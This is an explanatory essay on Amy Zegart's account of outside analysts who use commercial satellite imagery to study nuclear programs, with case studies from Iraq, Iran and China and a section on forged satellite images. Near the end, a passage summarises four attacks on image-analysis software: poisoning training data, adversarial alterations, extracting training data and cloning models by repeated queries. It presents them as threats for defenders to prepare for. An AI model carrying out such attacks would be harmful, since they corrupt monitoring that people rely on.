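# Amy Zegart on Amateur Nuclear Sleuths and the Democratization of Intelligence

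## What Zegart argues about nuclear intelligence outside government

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis that uses only information anyone can legally obtain, such as commercial satellite images, social media posts and trade records. For most of the Cold War, it could show little about nuclear weapons programs because the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the satellites able to photograph a suspected site, and both kept the pictures secret. Private companies now sell far sharper pictures than the first spy satellites took, and people without access to classified information use them to locate nuclear tests, find missile silos and check government claims.

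Amy Zegart is a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution who has studied American intelligence agencies for thirty years. She argues that commercial satellites, the internet and machine learning have ended the government monopoly on nuclear intelligence. She calls the outsiders who now do this work nuclear sleuths, and argues that they can cause harm even when they are right.

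Zegart and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, first made the wider argument in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They warned that intelligence agencies rebuilt after 2001 to fight terrorism were losing their traditional advantages to new technology. That December, Zegart made the nuclear argument in *The Self-Appointed Spies Who Use Google Earth to Sniff Out Nukes*, published in *The Atlantic* and reprinted by Defense One as *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*. This is the most optimistic version of her argument. She mentioned that errors could go viral and adversaries could be forewarned, but concluded that the trend would probably be a "boon" to nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

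The essay grew into a book of the same name, published in February 2022. Zegart told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that she spent two years and a whole chapter of the book on "nuclear citizen detectives". In FSI's *Surveilling the Future of American Intelligence*, a Stanford interview, she said they were also her biggest surprise, because nuclear threats are where one would most expect spy agencies to have a monopoly.

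Zegart makes her argument most fully in a scholarly chapter, *Understanding New Nuclear Threats* (2023), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. She worked on it around the time of workshops in November 2019 and July 2020, so many of its figures date from those years. Her conclusion is more guarded than the one in *The Atlantic*, and she ends with open questions about when transparency helps and when it hurts.

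In her February 2023 testimony to Congress, *Intelligence Community Reform with Think Tank Leaders* (2023), Zegart called for a new agency devoted to open-source intelligence, arguing that such work languishes inside organizations focused on secrets. She repeated the proposal that August in *I Spy a Problem* (2023), a chapter on intelligence budgets, and in October she condensed the nuclear argument into slides for the Energy Department's advisory board, *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (2023). Congress has taken at least a smaller step. By April 2025 the House Intelligence Committee had an OSINT subcommittee, whose chair was meeting companies that sell to the intelligence agencies, according to the committee's *OSINT Subcommittee Chair Wagner Holds Industry Roundtable on Open Source Intelligence* (2025). Zegart's recent work is broader. Morgan (2026), in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting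 the Rules of Power*, introduces an October 2026 conversation in which Zegart discussed the power of private technology companies, the testing of AI models, drones, and a book on political risk that she is finishing with Condoleezza Rice.

### Why governments get it wrong too

Zegart acknowledges that government intelligence is fallible too. States go to great lengths to hide nuclear work, and her 2023 chapter gives examples. Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know that the Manhattan Project existed. The Soviet Union built three plutonium production reactors inside a mountain. When Nikita Khrushchev shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, his planners told the crews to pack for a cold climate, and the captains learned their destination only in the mid-Atlantic. Saddam Hussein hid facilities in a palm grove and buried the power lines that would have revealed them from above.

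Judging the agencies' performance is hard as well, because their failures become public while their successes stay secret or are forgotten. In 2003 the CIA discovered that a German ship was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials had the ship stopped and, together with the British, confronted Muammar Qaddafi, who gave up his weapons programs that December. Zegart thinks few people remember this because Libya's civil war later overshadowed it. Judgments also change with time. The Cuban missile crisis was long considered a clear success because American U-2 planes spotted the missile sites before they became operational. It looked worse once historians learned that the Soviets also had tactical nuclear missiles ready for use on the island.

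Zegart considers a 2014 study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount the best assessment of how accurate American nuclear intelligence has been. They took 17 cases in which a country is known to have pursued a bomb and compared American intelligence estimates with what later came to light. They judged the estimates right in three cases (China, Pakistan and Brazil), too low in five (the Soviet Union, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, and Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War) and too high in nine (Argentina, France, Germany, India, Iran, Libya, North Korea, South Africa, and Iraq again before the 2003 invasion). Of the twelve explanations they tested for the errors, the two that held up best were that American policy toward a country can create blind spots in collection and analysis, and that analysts tend to misjudge a government's intent or resolve.

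Zegart objects that this standard of accuracy is unrealistic. A 1959 estimate held that France could test a bomb by that November. France tested one three months later, and Montgomery and Mount scored the estimate as an overestimate. In August 1964, American analysts expected a Chinese test after the end of the year but said they could not rule out an earlier one. China tested in October, and they scored that as an underestimate. She also points out that plans slip for reasons nobody can foresee. A German analyst who predicted D-Day for June 5, 1944 would have been right about Eisenhower's plan but wrong about the date, because bad weather delayed the landing by a day.

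The objection is fair, but her examples barely change the tally. Montgomery and Mount already count China as one of three correct estimates. Only France would move to the correct group, making the totals four correct, five too low and eight too high, so overestimates would still be the most common result.

She also draws on Cullen Nutt, who found that intelligence agencies overcorrect for past mistakes. After overestimating Iraq's program in 2003, American analysts demanded much stronger proof about Syria in 2007. Israeli intelligence, which had underestimated Libya's program, required less proof than before and discovered the reactor that Syria was secretly building.

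The errors identified in the scorecard are useful for judging outsiders. A sharper photograph shows a building more clearly, but not what a government intends to do with it. Outsiders might help more with the blind spots because no administration sets their questions, though they have their own interests.

### Satellites, connectivity and machine learning

Zegart identifies three causes of what she calls the democratization of intelligence, the spread of these abilities from a few governments to anyone with an internet connection. She gives the most figures for one of them, satellites. The usual measure of their images is resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite, achieved 12 meters in 1960, after thirteen failed missions. Commercial satellites got below ten meters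 in the 1990s, and one got below two meters in 2000. By 2019, 25 commercial satellites had a resolution below two meters, including 19 below one meter. The best commercial images had reached 31 centimeters in 2014, fine enough to show manhole covers, building vents and the different cylinders that nuclear plants store outdoors. Resolution applies to both length and width, so going from 12 meters to 31 centimeters gives roughly 1,500 times as much detail for the same area.

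Satellite images have become even sharper since then. Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, reports in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that several companies now offer a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, enough to see people. He recalls that around 2010 the best affordable images had a resolution close to one meter.

He also writes that companies with larger fleets can photograph the entire globe every day at 50 centimeters. That figure needs caution because he names no company for it, and it would be a very large jump from what Zegart recorded for Planet. Planet, a San Francisco firm with more than 150 satellites, offered images of any chosen target up to twice a day at three meters or 72 centimeters, and photographing the whole globe is much harder than photographing chosen targets. Earlier claims about fleets have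 exceeded what companies had in orbit. In the *Atlantic* article, Zegart credited the Seattle company BlackSky with 60 satellites, but in the chapter she gives it four imaging satellites in orbit and a plan for 60.

Frequent pictures matter because analysts learn most by comparing them. Two images of a site taken a day apart can show trucks or digging that images taken months apart would miss.

Prices fell even faster than resolution improved. A single image once cost nearly $4,000 and later as little as $10, a figure Zegart takes from Frank Pabian, a satellite-image analyst and former chief nuclear inspector in Iraq for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Google Earth is free, and its images range in resolution from 15 meters to 30 centimeters. But $10 is the lowest price, and an analyst who follows one site for months needs many recent, sharp images. Korda still finds that the necessary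 imagery can be "prohibitively expensive for individual researchers". Providers can also restrict access, as Planet did with its images of Iran during the 2026 war, according to CSIS's *Responding to OSINT*.

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, and clouds cover about half the planet at any time. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into one picture. If it later repeats its flight path, software can compare the two images and detect tiny changes in the ground. In one of Korda's examples, an ordinary photograph shows only that a road leads into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something, perhaps construction or heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between the two dates. When Zegart wrote, most outside groups still relied on ordinary images, and only some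 had begun to use radar.

The next cause Zegart gives is connectivity. About 15 percent of the world's people were online in 2000, and more than half were by 2022. Their phones record pictures, locations and even tremors, so they collect intelligence even unintentionally. The internet also spreads analysts' mistakes as fast as their findings.

The third cause Zegart gives is machine learning. Trained software can search thousands of images for known kinds of sites, watch those sites for changes, and sift trade documents or the hidden data attached to photographs. Her main example is a University of Missouri search for missile sites in China. She also includes online crowdsourcing in this category, citing projects such as Geo4Nonpro, which has brought together several hundred imagery experts since 2016 to study pictures related to nuclear proliferation. Of the three causes, this one had produced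 the fewest results when she wrote. She reports no secret nuclear site that outsiders found with machine learning, and the discoveries she describes came from people who knew what to look for.

### Who the sleuths are

Zegart sorts nuclear sleuths outside government into six kinds: academics and former officials, companies that sell analysis, nonprofit organizations, journalists, advocacy groups, and hobbyists. She then compares their world with that of the US government's intelligence agencies, known collectively as the Intelligence Community.

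| | Outside government | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Mixed: informing the public, funding, profit, politics, fun | Giving US policymakers an advantage in their decisions |
| Membership | Open to anyone with an internet connection | Closed: strict hiring rules and security clearances |
| Training | No formal program | Extensive |
| Peer review | Voluntary and informal | Mandatory and formal |
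| Sensors | Many, less capable but improving | Few, highly sophisticated |
| Speed | Faster | Slower |

Government and outside analysts differ less than the columns suggest. The agencies also buy commercial images, $300 million worth in 2019, so outsiders have few pictures that government analysts lack. Zegart also concedes that formal review does not always prevent mistakes, since American analysts had it when they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

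"Amateur" is a poor word for most of the people in the left-hand column. In her summary of *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, Zegart describes the sleuths as a few experts among a majority of amateurs. Her own list of the major players, printed in the 2023 chapter, does not support this. It has 17 entries: six nonprofits, four commercial publishers or analysts, three university centers, two entries for journalism, one Iranian opposition group and one hobbyist, Jacob Bogle, a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea. There may well be many enthusiasts who are not on the list. But the findings she praises come mostly from people like Siegfried Hecker, who once directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and Pabian, who worked with him at Stanford. David Schmerler, whose colleagues call him "Geolocation Jesus" for his skill at working out where a picture was taken from what it shows,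 does this for a living at a research center in California. These people are skilled but lack security clearances.

However, Korda writes that most experts outside government taught themselves. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen did, and he has counted nuclear weapons for more than twenty years.

### Benefits and risks

Zegart argues that nuclear sleuths outside government add to the number of people watching for secret sites, checking compliance with treaties and exposing false alarms. Their varied backgrounds bring new perspectives to the evidence, and they publish quickly, without waiting for approval. The most important benefit, in her view, is that officials can show unclassified findings to allies, inspectors, the public and even adversaries without revealing a secret source. She adds that public evidence makes it harder for politicians to cherry-pick intelligence.

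Against these she sets five risks:

- Untrained analysts misread images, and their errors can spread and reach policymakers before anyone corrects them.
- Governments or political groups can plant forged pictures, videos and documents for the sleuths to find, or pose as sleuths themselves.
- Accurate findings can destroy a useful fiction, a pretence that rival governments both see through but keep up because it lets them avoid escalation.
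- Outsiders who need attention and funding announce as discoveries what the agencies already know, and officials then lose time explaining this to Congress.
- Publishing how a secret was found teaches its owner to hide it better, which she calls the countermeasure risk.

Errors and forgeries also take intelligence agencies' time away from their own work. Only governments can check a public claim against secret sources, so their agencies become what Zegart calls verifiers of last resort. She suggests that the total supply of reliable nuclear intelligence could therefore shrink. This is possible, but she does not measure the hours lost or the hours that good outside work saves.

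In the October 2023 slides, Zegart dropped the repetition of known facts from her list and kept the other four items. In her testimony, she added that adversaries can use the same images, as Iran did in 2020 to watch American forces in Iraq before firing missiles at them.

Nobody knows how often outside analysts help or do harm. Zegart acknowledges in the 2023 chapter that no public study compares the usefulness of outside nuclear analysis with that of classified analysis, so her evidence consists mainly of cases, supported by interviews. She says the successes she describes are the best in the field. Allison Puccioni, a former government image analyst who now works outside government, told Zegart that the open-source community hardly ever refutes an article, so an unknown number of mistakes probably remain uncorrected.

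Governments occasionally publish figures that allow a direct check of outside estimates. According to Korda, Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris calculated in 2010 that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads, and as they prepared to publish, the Obama administration declassified the true number, 5,113. Their estimate was remarkably close, but the United States publishes its budgets and answers freedom-of-information requests, which makes its nuclear program easier to study than North Korea's or Iran's.

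## Iraq and Iran: a misread image, a real enrichment plant and a faked one

### The Iraqi bomb test that never happened

In *Was this Saddam's bomb?*, published in the *Sunday Times* on February 25, the British journalist and filmmaker Gwynne Roberts (2001) reported that Saddam Hussein had secretly tested a nuclear bomb. UN weapons inspectors had been out of Iraq since 1998. Roberts had met a man in northern Iraq who called himself "Leone" and claimed to be a scientist from Saddam's nuclear program. As Zegart retells it, Leone sketched bomb designs through the night and showed Roberts a photograph of a warhead that Iraq had allegedly bought from Russia.

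Leone also said the test took place in a cavern under Lake Rezzaza, southwest of Baghdad, at 10:30 a.m. on September 19, 1989. StrategyPage's *Iraq* (2001), a summary from that March, gives these details and a yield of ten kilotons. A second former scientist and a former aide to Saddam's son Uday seemed to support the story, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the University of Vermont's *AFF/ROGUE STATES/IRAQ*.

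Roberts bought commercial satellite images of the area from before and after the supposed test and had Bhupendra Jasani, a professor at King's College London, analyze them. Jasani thought they confirmed Leone's account. Pabian, the former chief nuclear inspector in Iraq, reviewed the same images and found an ordinary explanation for each feature.

| What Jasani saw | What Pabian found |
|---|---|
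| A wide tunnel running under the lake | Farmland watered by a natural spring |
| A railway line | A paved dual-lane highway |
| A huge rectangular structure at the entrance to a shaft | An irrigated field |
| An unusually sensitive military zone with forty buildings | Two conventional ammunition depots with typical storage bunkers |

Digging a tunnel as large as Jasani believed existed would also have produced an enormous amount of earth, but no image showed anyone removing, storing or replacing it.

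Leone's precision made the story easy to test by other means. A ten-kiloton explosion in solid rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 5 earthquake, and instruments in other countries record it. A large enough cavern can muffle the shaking, but digging one would leave even more earth to hide. Pabian and Terry Wallace, a geophysicist who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, used seismological evidence to refute the story and sent it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In June 2001 the chief UN arms inspector, Hans Blix, reported to the Security Council that the claim was "totally wrong", according to Global Policy Forum's *Did Iraq Conduct a Clandestine Nuclear Test?* (2001). Blix also had evidence from earlier flights and ground inspections.

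The refutation took less than four months, but in 2022 Zegart found Roberts's investigation, which the BBC had broadcast in March 2001, still online and uncorrected.

### What image analysis requires

Jasani, who made this mistake, was a professor, not a hobbyist. He may have made it partly because Leone had described a tunnel under the lake before anyone bought the images, and Jasani then thought he saw one where Leone had said it was.

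Few people are used to seeing the world from directly overhead. A field and a flat roof can both appear as plain rectangles, so an analyst has to judge shape, size, texture, shadow and surroundings together. Analysts can also use shadows to measure height. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a tower on level ground casts a shadow as long as the tower is tall, and at other angles simple trigonometry gives the height. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence*, a collection of articles and podcasts on such methods, includes guides to measuring structures this way. Interpreting radar images requires separate training.

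Interpreting images of nuclear sites also requires knowing what happens inside them. Jeffrey Lewis, the nonproliferation researcher who founded Arms Control Wonk, explains in SPIE's *Satellite warriors* that analysts never see a nuclear weapon and are lucky to see a vehicle carrying one. They study infrastructure and infer the rest. For example, an enrichment plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium useful in reactors and bombs from the more common kind. The plant needs large open halls for the centrifuges, and heavy ventilation if it is underground. Someone who doesn't know this won't notice when the ventilation is missing.

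Zegart gives several examples of misreadings. A magazine identified a livestock pen as the site of India's 1998 nuclear test. A suspected centrifuge plant in Syria was a cotton mill, and a possible reactor foundation in Iran belonged to a hotel. An Israeli television report mistook a large elevator for an Iranian rocket on its launch pad. Outside analysts helped correct several of these errors, which supports Zegart's view that they can expose false alarms, although her examples include only mistakes that somebody caught.

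### Natanz: who found it and who understood it

On August 14, 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. The NCRI wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so it had an obvious interest in making it look dangerous. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), Jafarzadeh, the group's representative, placed one site about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan, on the old road to Natanz. Jafarzadeh said that Iran was disguising it as a project to combat desertification and running it through a front company called Kala-Electric. The other site, near Arak, was for heavy water, which one type of reactor uses.

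NCRI officials called the Natanz site a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). Their remarks did not mention enrichment there. A fuel production plant makes reactor fuel from uranium that has usually been enriched elsewhere. Enrichment is more worrying because the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also produce material for bombs.

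David Albright and Corey Hinderstein worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright founded. They used the NCRI's rough directions to search the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe and found an image of Natanz taken on September 16, 2002. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) wrote that Natanz was probably not a fuel fabrication plant. The type of buildings and information from other sources pointed to gas centrifuges.

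In FDD's podcast interview *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025), Albright recalled that the Institute had been looking for an Iranian centrifuge plant for a couple of years and used its own sources as well as the photograph to identify Natanz. CNN confirmed the finding independently before reporting it.

Albright and Hinderstein published a fuller analysis, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, in March 2003. They measured two underground halls of about 190 by 170 meters, or some 32,000 square meters each. The walls were very thick, and the vehicle tunnel seemed designed to stop a bomb from flying straight in. Allowing roughly one square meter per centrifuge, they estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. At up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) per machine each year, the plant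 could reach 250,000 units a year. Iran's announced reactors would need about 600,000 units a year, but three bombs a year would need only about 10,000, or 4 percent of the plant's capacity.

The plant's size left its purpose unclear. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that it was far larger than a weapons program needed, which supported Iran's claim that it wanted reactor fuel, but that Iran could divert a small part of it to weapons work or build a smaller plant elsewhere. Floor space also doesn't show how many centrifuges a government will install. In 2025 Albright estimated that Natanz had about 15,000.

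Timing also mattered, because the halls were still open to the sky in September 2002 and Iran then covered them. A sequence of pictures from the Institute for Science and International Security (2006) shows the burial up to January 2006. An analyst who had only the last image could not have measured the halls.

IAEA officials finally visited on February 21, 2003. They saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and parts for another thousand, but no uranium in the machines. Zegart mistakenly writes that Natanz was already producing enriched uranium when Albright and Hinderstein analyzed it. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran put nuclear material into a single centrifuge there for a test on June 25, 2003. Iran admitted it had made centrifuge parts at Kala-Electric, the company the NCRI had named. The NCRI had correctly identified the plant's location and who was behind it, but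 had been wrong about its purpose.

Lewis disputes that the NCRI discovered anything. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), he relies mainly on the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. Hibbs also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the exact coordinates in mid-2002, some weeks before the NCRI's press conference. Lewis concludes that somebody leaked the information to the NCRI, which then garbled it. He repeated the argument in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), after the NCRI publicized an official's remark that seemed to credit it with the discovery.

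Hibbs's sources were unnamed officials, and American intelligence agencies had reason to deny that an exile group had beaten them. But Lewis adds that the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed the timing of the briefing, and ElBaradei had less reason to protect the agencies' reputation. So Washington probably knew first. The leak is harder to establish. The NCRI credited its own research and a network inside Iran, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that many believe Israeli intelligence supplied the information. Lewis expects certainty only when governments declassify their files.

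Zegart cites Lewis's 2007 post in a footnote but still lists Natanz among the secrets that outsiders uncovered. Natanz better supports her argument about shareable evidence. According to Albright, the IAEA already knew about the site, but Iran kept postponing the agency's visit, so the Institute went public. ElBaradei's office was nervous beforehand and telephoned afterward to thank Albright. Governments may have learned little from the Institute, but Iran now had to answer questions in public.

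### Matiran: the plant that was not there

On February 24, 2015, while Iran and six world powers were finishing negotiations to limit Iran's nuclear program, the NCRI announced another secret site. It said Iran was enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges beneath the Tehran premises of a company called Matiran. The group's evidence was a satellite image, photographs of the interior and a picture of a heavy door, which it said Iran had lined with lead to contain radiation.

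Lewis, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, refuted this with his colleagues in about a week. In *Overview*, a guide for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he writes that they began with the company, which was real. It made passports and identity cards, its employees had LinkedIn profiles, and its representatives attended trade conferences.

The team next looked for signs of construction between 2004 and 2008, when the NCRI said Iran had built the plant. Builders normally dig a pit for such a facility, put up the structure and cover it with earth, as they did at Natanz. None of the seven Google Earth images of the Matiran site from those years showed unusual construction. The images could not rule out a tunnel dug from inside a building, so the team then looked for signs that a plant was operating.

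Centrifuges need a lot of electricity, and people and machines underground need air. Lewis found neither a power substation nor ventilation equipment, although both are visible at Fordow, an underground Iranian enrichment plant. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Phil Baxter (2015), a doctoral student, checked winter images for bare patches, because warm air from underground vents should melt the snow above them. There were none.

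Baxter also found no motor vehicle on the grounds in more than a dozen images over ten years, and thought it odd that a delivery truck never appeared. This was weaker evidence, because foreign contractors visited Matiran regularly and vehicles presumably came and went between satellite images.

The size of the supposed plant was another problem. Tamara Patton, a researcher who had studied at the same institute in California, used photographs of known Iranian and North Korean centrifuge plants to build 3D computer models of them. The NCRI had described four narrow halls. Patton's models showed how difficult it would be to fit the centrifuges in them with supporting equipment, such as the ovens that heat canisters of uranium compound to turn it into gas.

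The door made no sense either, since uranium mostly gives off alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop. Iran's known enrichment plants had ordinary doors. Outside analysts soon found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that made bank vault doors. The NCRI responded by releasing a copy of the photograph to show that it had not downloaded the image from the company's website.

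Lewis's team then examined the photograph's metadata, the hidden record of when and how it was taken. Zegart writes that the metadata pointed to another company's warehouse, but Lewis says it contained no location. The team placed the door at the manufacturer's site by matching its surroundings with other photographs of the factory, which seemed to belong to the same set.

Finally, they looked for somebody who had been inside. Volunteers who contribute to OpenStreetMap, a free online map, can upload records of their journeys from their phones. A man whom Lewis calls "SK" had uploaded four, showing that he traveled to and from Matiran on consecutive days in 2014. The timestamps showed that he had sat in traffic but had passed without delay through places where the NCRI claimed there were roadblocks. Lewis emailed him, and SK replied that the company made secure documents and that foreign contractors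 visited constantly. To make sure he was genuine, Lewis checked SK's social media accounts and worked out his hobbies and marital status, as well as the employer and home address that SK had chosen to withhold.

Zegart writes that the team "showed conclusively" that all the evidence was fabricated. Lewis concludes more cautiously that the site "probably" does not house a secret centrifuge plant. His wording fits the evidence better, since the satellite image was real and nobody searched the basement. Still, the separate lines of evidence agree, and an error in one would not make the NCRI's claim credible.

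The American government said it did not believe the claim, and the negotiations continued. Lewis contrasts this with North Korea in 1998, when American analysts saw a large underground construction site in classified images and some suspected a secret reactor. The suspicion leaked to the *New York Times*, and the United States spent months negotiating access to the site, which proved unsuitable for a reactor. Lewis gives open-source work part of the credit for the better outcome in 2015. That is plausible, though the American government also had its own intelligence on Iran and wanted a deal.

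Anyone who trusted the NCRI because of Natanz would also have believed its false claim about Matiran, but dismissing the group as an interested party would have meant missing Natanz. The group's motives were much the same both times. The difference was in the evidence on the ground, since only Natanz had huge excavations and halls of the right size.

### The 2020 fire at Natanz

Governments also have a stake in the information they release. After a fire at Natanz on July 2, 2020, Iran's Atomic Energy Organization released a photograph and described an "incident" affecting an "industrial shed" under construction. Zegart opened her 2023 slides with this photograph, then showed the view from above.

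Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, the parent of Lewis's center, identified the building as a new centrifuge assembly workshop, according to Frantzman (2020), in *Natanz explosion*. Images from July 4 and 5 showed the damage. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, judged that the main assembly hall had suffered extensive and probably irreparable damage. The building, inaugurated in 2018, was critical to Iran's plans to mass-produce advanced centrifuges.

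Their assessment came out on July 8. Iran had already admitted that the fire had set back its centrifuge program, according to a July 5 news report cited in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly* (2020). The assessment let people outside Iran judge the size of the setback for themselves, but it did not force the admission. By October, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian were following work on a replacement in the nearby mountains (*Update on New Construction Activity at Natanz*, 2020).

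### Forged satellite images

The photograph of the door at Matiran was genuine, but its caption was deceptive. In her 2023 chapter, Zegart warns about deepfakes, which are harder to detect. These are realistic pictures, sound or video made or altered with artificial intelligence. She imagines a video in which a foreign leader discusses a secret nuclear program with his inner circle. The leader denies it, but nobody can be sure whether the video is real. She points out that a forger who only wants to cause confusion does not have to convince everyone.

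Forged satellite images are older than these tools. Russia faked one in 2014 after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine, and others circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). AI has made them much easier to produce, because a forger can take a real picture from Google Earth and ask a program to add fire or rubble.

The best-documented case comes from the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. The post received more than 950,000 views. Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, that researchers had found the post used an altered Google Earth image of an American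 base in Bahrain.

DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 10, 2025, with every vehicle in the same position. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) reports that a Google tool also detected SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI programs add to their images. But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic satellite images showed damage there. A forgery is harder to dismiss when it resembles a real event, and exposing it can make people doubt that the event happened.

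Another forger pretended to be an open-source analyst. An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a real satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai, to post pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The company said it had no account on X. DW found that the smoke plumes in one picture were nearly identical, as though someone had copied one explosion across a real image of the site. A separate fake of burning Qatari oil fields still had the watermark of Google's Gemini in its corner.

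These forgers carelessly used public images that anyone could look up, and some used software that marks its output. A more careful forger could avoid both mistakes, and satellite companies' wartime limits on new images of the region left fewer genuine pictures for comparison. But none of these fakes claimed to show a hidden nuclear site. To convincingly show a secret enrichment plant, a forged image would also have to pass checks like those at Matiran, against older pictures, power lines and the space that centrifuges need.

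Attackers can also deceive software that searches satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) describes four kinds of attack. An attacker can tamper with the images used to train a program so that it learns incorrectly. A government can make small changes to an object or a picture that cause a trained program to misclassify it, even if a person would not notice them. Attackers may also extract the program's training data, which could expose sensitive information, or query the program repeatedly until they can build a working copy.

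Outside analysts already use such software on nuclear targets. Jingjie He cites a 2021 project by Stanford, the defense publisher Janes and two satellite-data companies that used machine learning to help identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran. The article warns that camouflage could in theory also create decoys that overwhelm the system with false alarms. It recommends strict control over training data, programs designed to resist manipulation, and constant monitoring for odd results. Researchers have not yet thoroughly studied how well adversarial camouflage would work against satellites. Analysts should prepare for its possible use against nuclear monitoring, but that use has not been documented, unlike the forged photographs from the Iran war.

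## China: a wrong warhead count, a machine search and the 2021 missile silos

### Three thousand warheads

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, so outsiders have to estimate it. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, and his students concluded that China was probably hiding 3,000 nuclear weapons in tunnels, far more than anyone else had estimated. China's missile force had dug roughly 3,000 miles of these tunnels under mountains. Chinese state television had already reported on them, but their purpose was unclear. Karber asked the students to study the tunnels, and they used commercial satellite images, blogs, military journals and even a fictional television drama about the Chinese military.

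Zegart compares this estimate with others of around 200 warheads, which makes it 15 times too high. In Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*, she says it was about ten times too high. Both ratios are defensible, because declassified American estimates from the mid-1990s ranged from 200 to 300 warheads.

The students got to 3,000 by extending an old forecast, without accounting for what China had built since. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, found that they had taken an American intelligence projection from the 1960s, assumed it was accurate, and kept adding weapons at a constant rate. In *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, Zhang (2012) objected that newer data on China's nuclear materials pointed to a few hundred weapons.

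Karber's plutonium figures had an even weaker basis. Lewis traced them in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), with help from Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and searched through back issues of a magazine to find the original article. The trail ran as follows:

1. In 1986 Bradley Hahn, an American writer on China's nuclear forces, published a breakdown of the arsenal in *Navy International*.
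2. In 1995 *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine, printed such similar figures that Lewis thinks its writer copied Hahn's and adjusted them slightly.
3. A mathematics professor summarized the magazine article on Usenet, an early internet bulletin board, and mistakenly called its source a leaked Chinese military document.
4. An anonymous Usenet poster who had read only this summary added a list of plants that supposedly made China's plutonium and enriched uranium. The list was wrong.
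5. An essay under the name of a student in Singapore repeated the anonymous post.
6. Chinese bloggers discussed the essay, and Karber cited the bloggers.

One of those bloggers had noticed the resemblance to Hahn's article, which gave Karber's team a clue that its Chinese evidence was a recycled American estimate. Karber then published a new slide that attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to Chinese data from 1995. Kulacki reported in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the first sentence of the blog post cited for this figure named *The Trend*.

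Even without tracing the sources, a reader could see that the total was impossible, because China had too little fissile material. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would require 9 to 12 tons of plutonium. China had about 1.8 tons left after its nuclear tests, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. It had about 16 tons of highly enriched uranium, but 3,000 warheads would need at least 45. Kristensen's estimate was 240 warheads, because governments keep some material in reserve and warheads need missiles or aircraft to carry them.

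He also checked one of the study's satellite images. The students had identified a valley near Kunming as a base for the DF-31, a long-range missile carried on a large truck. Their source seemed to be a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen placed a picture of the truck over the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. The site looked more like a munitions depot.

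Zhang had a better explanation, that the long tunnels are a sign of a small arsenal China wants to protect. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles have to survive an attack for it to retaliate. In the 1980s it had no reliable nuclear bombers or missile submarines, and its liquid-fueled missiles took up to two hours to prepare. It could build many more missiles so that some would survive, or hide the few it had. In *China's Underground Great Wall*, published by the Belfer Center, Zhang explains that China chose to hide them, and that crews can move missiles through the tunnels by rail and truck and prepare them for launch unseen. He compares this to a missile submarine, which needs a whole ocean to hide about a hundred warheads.

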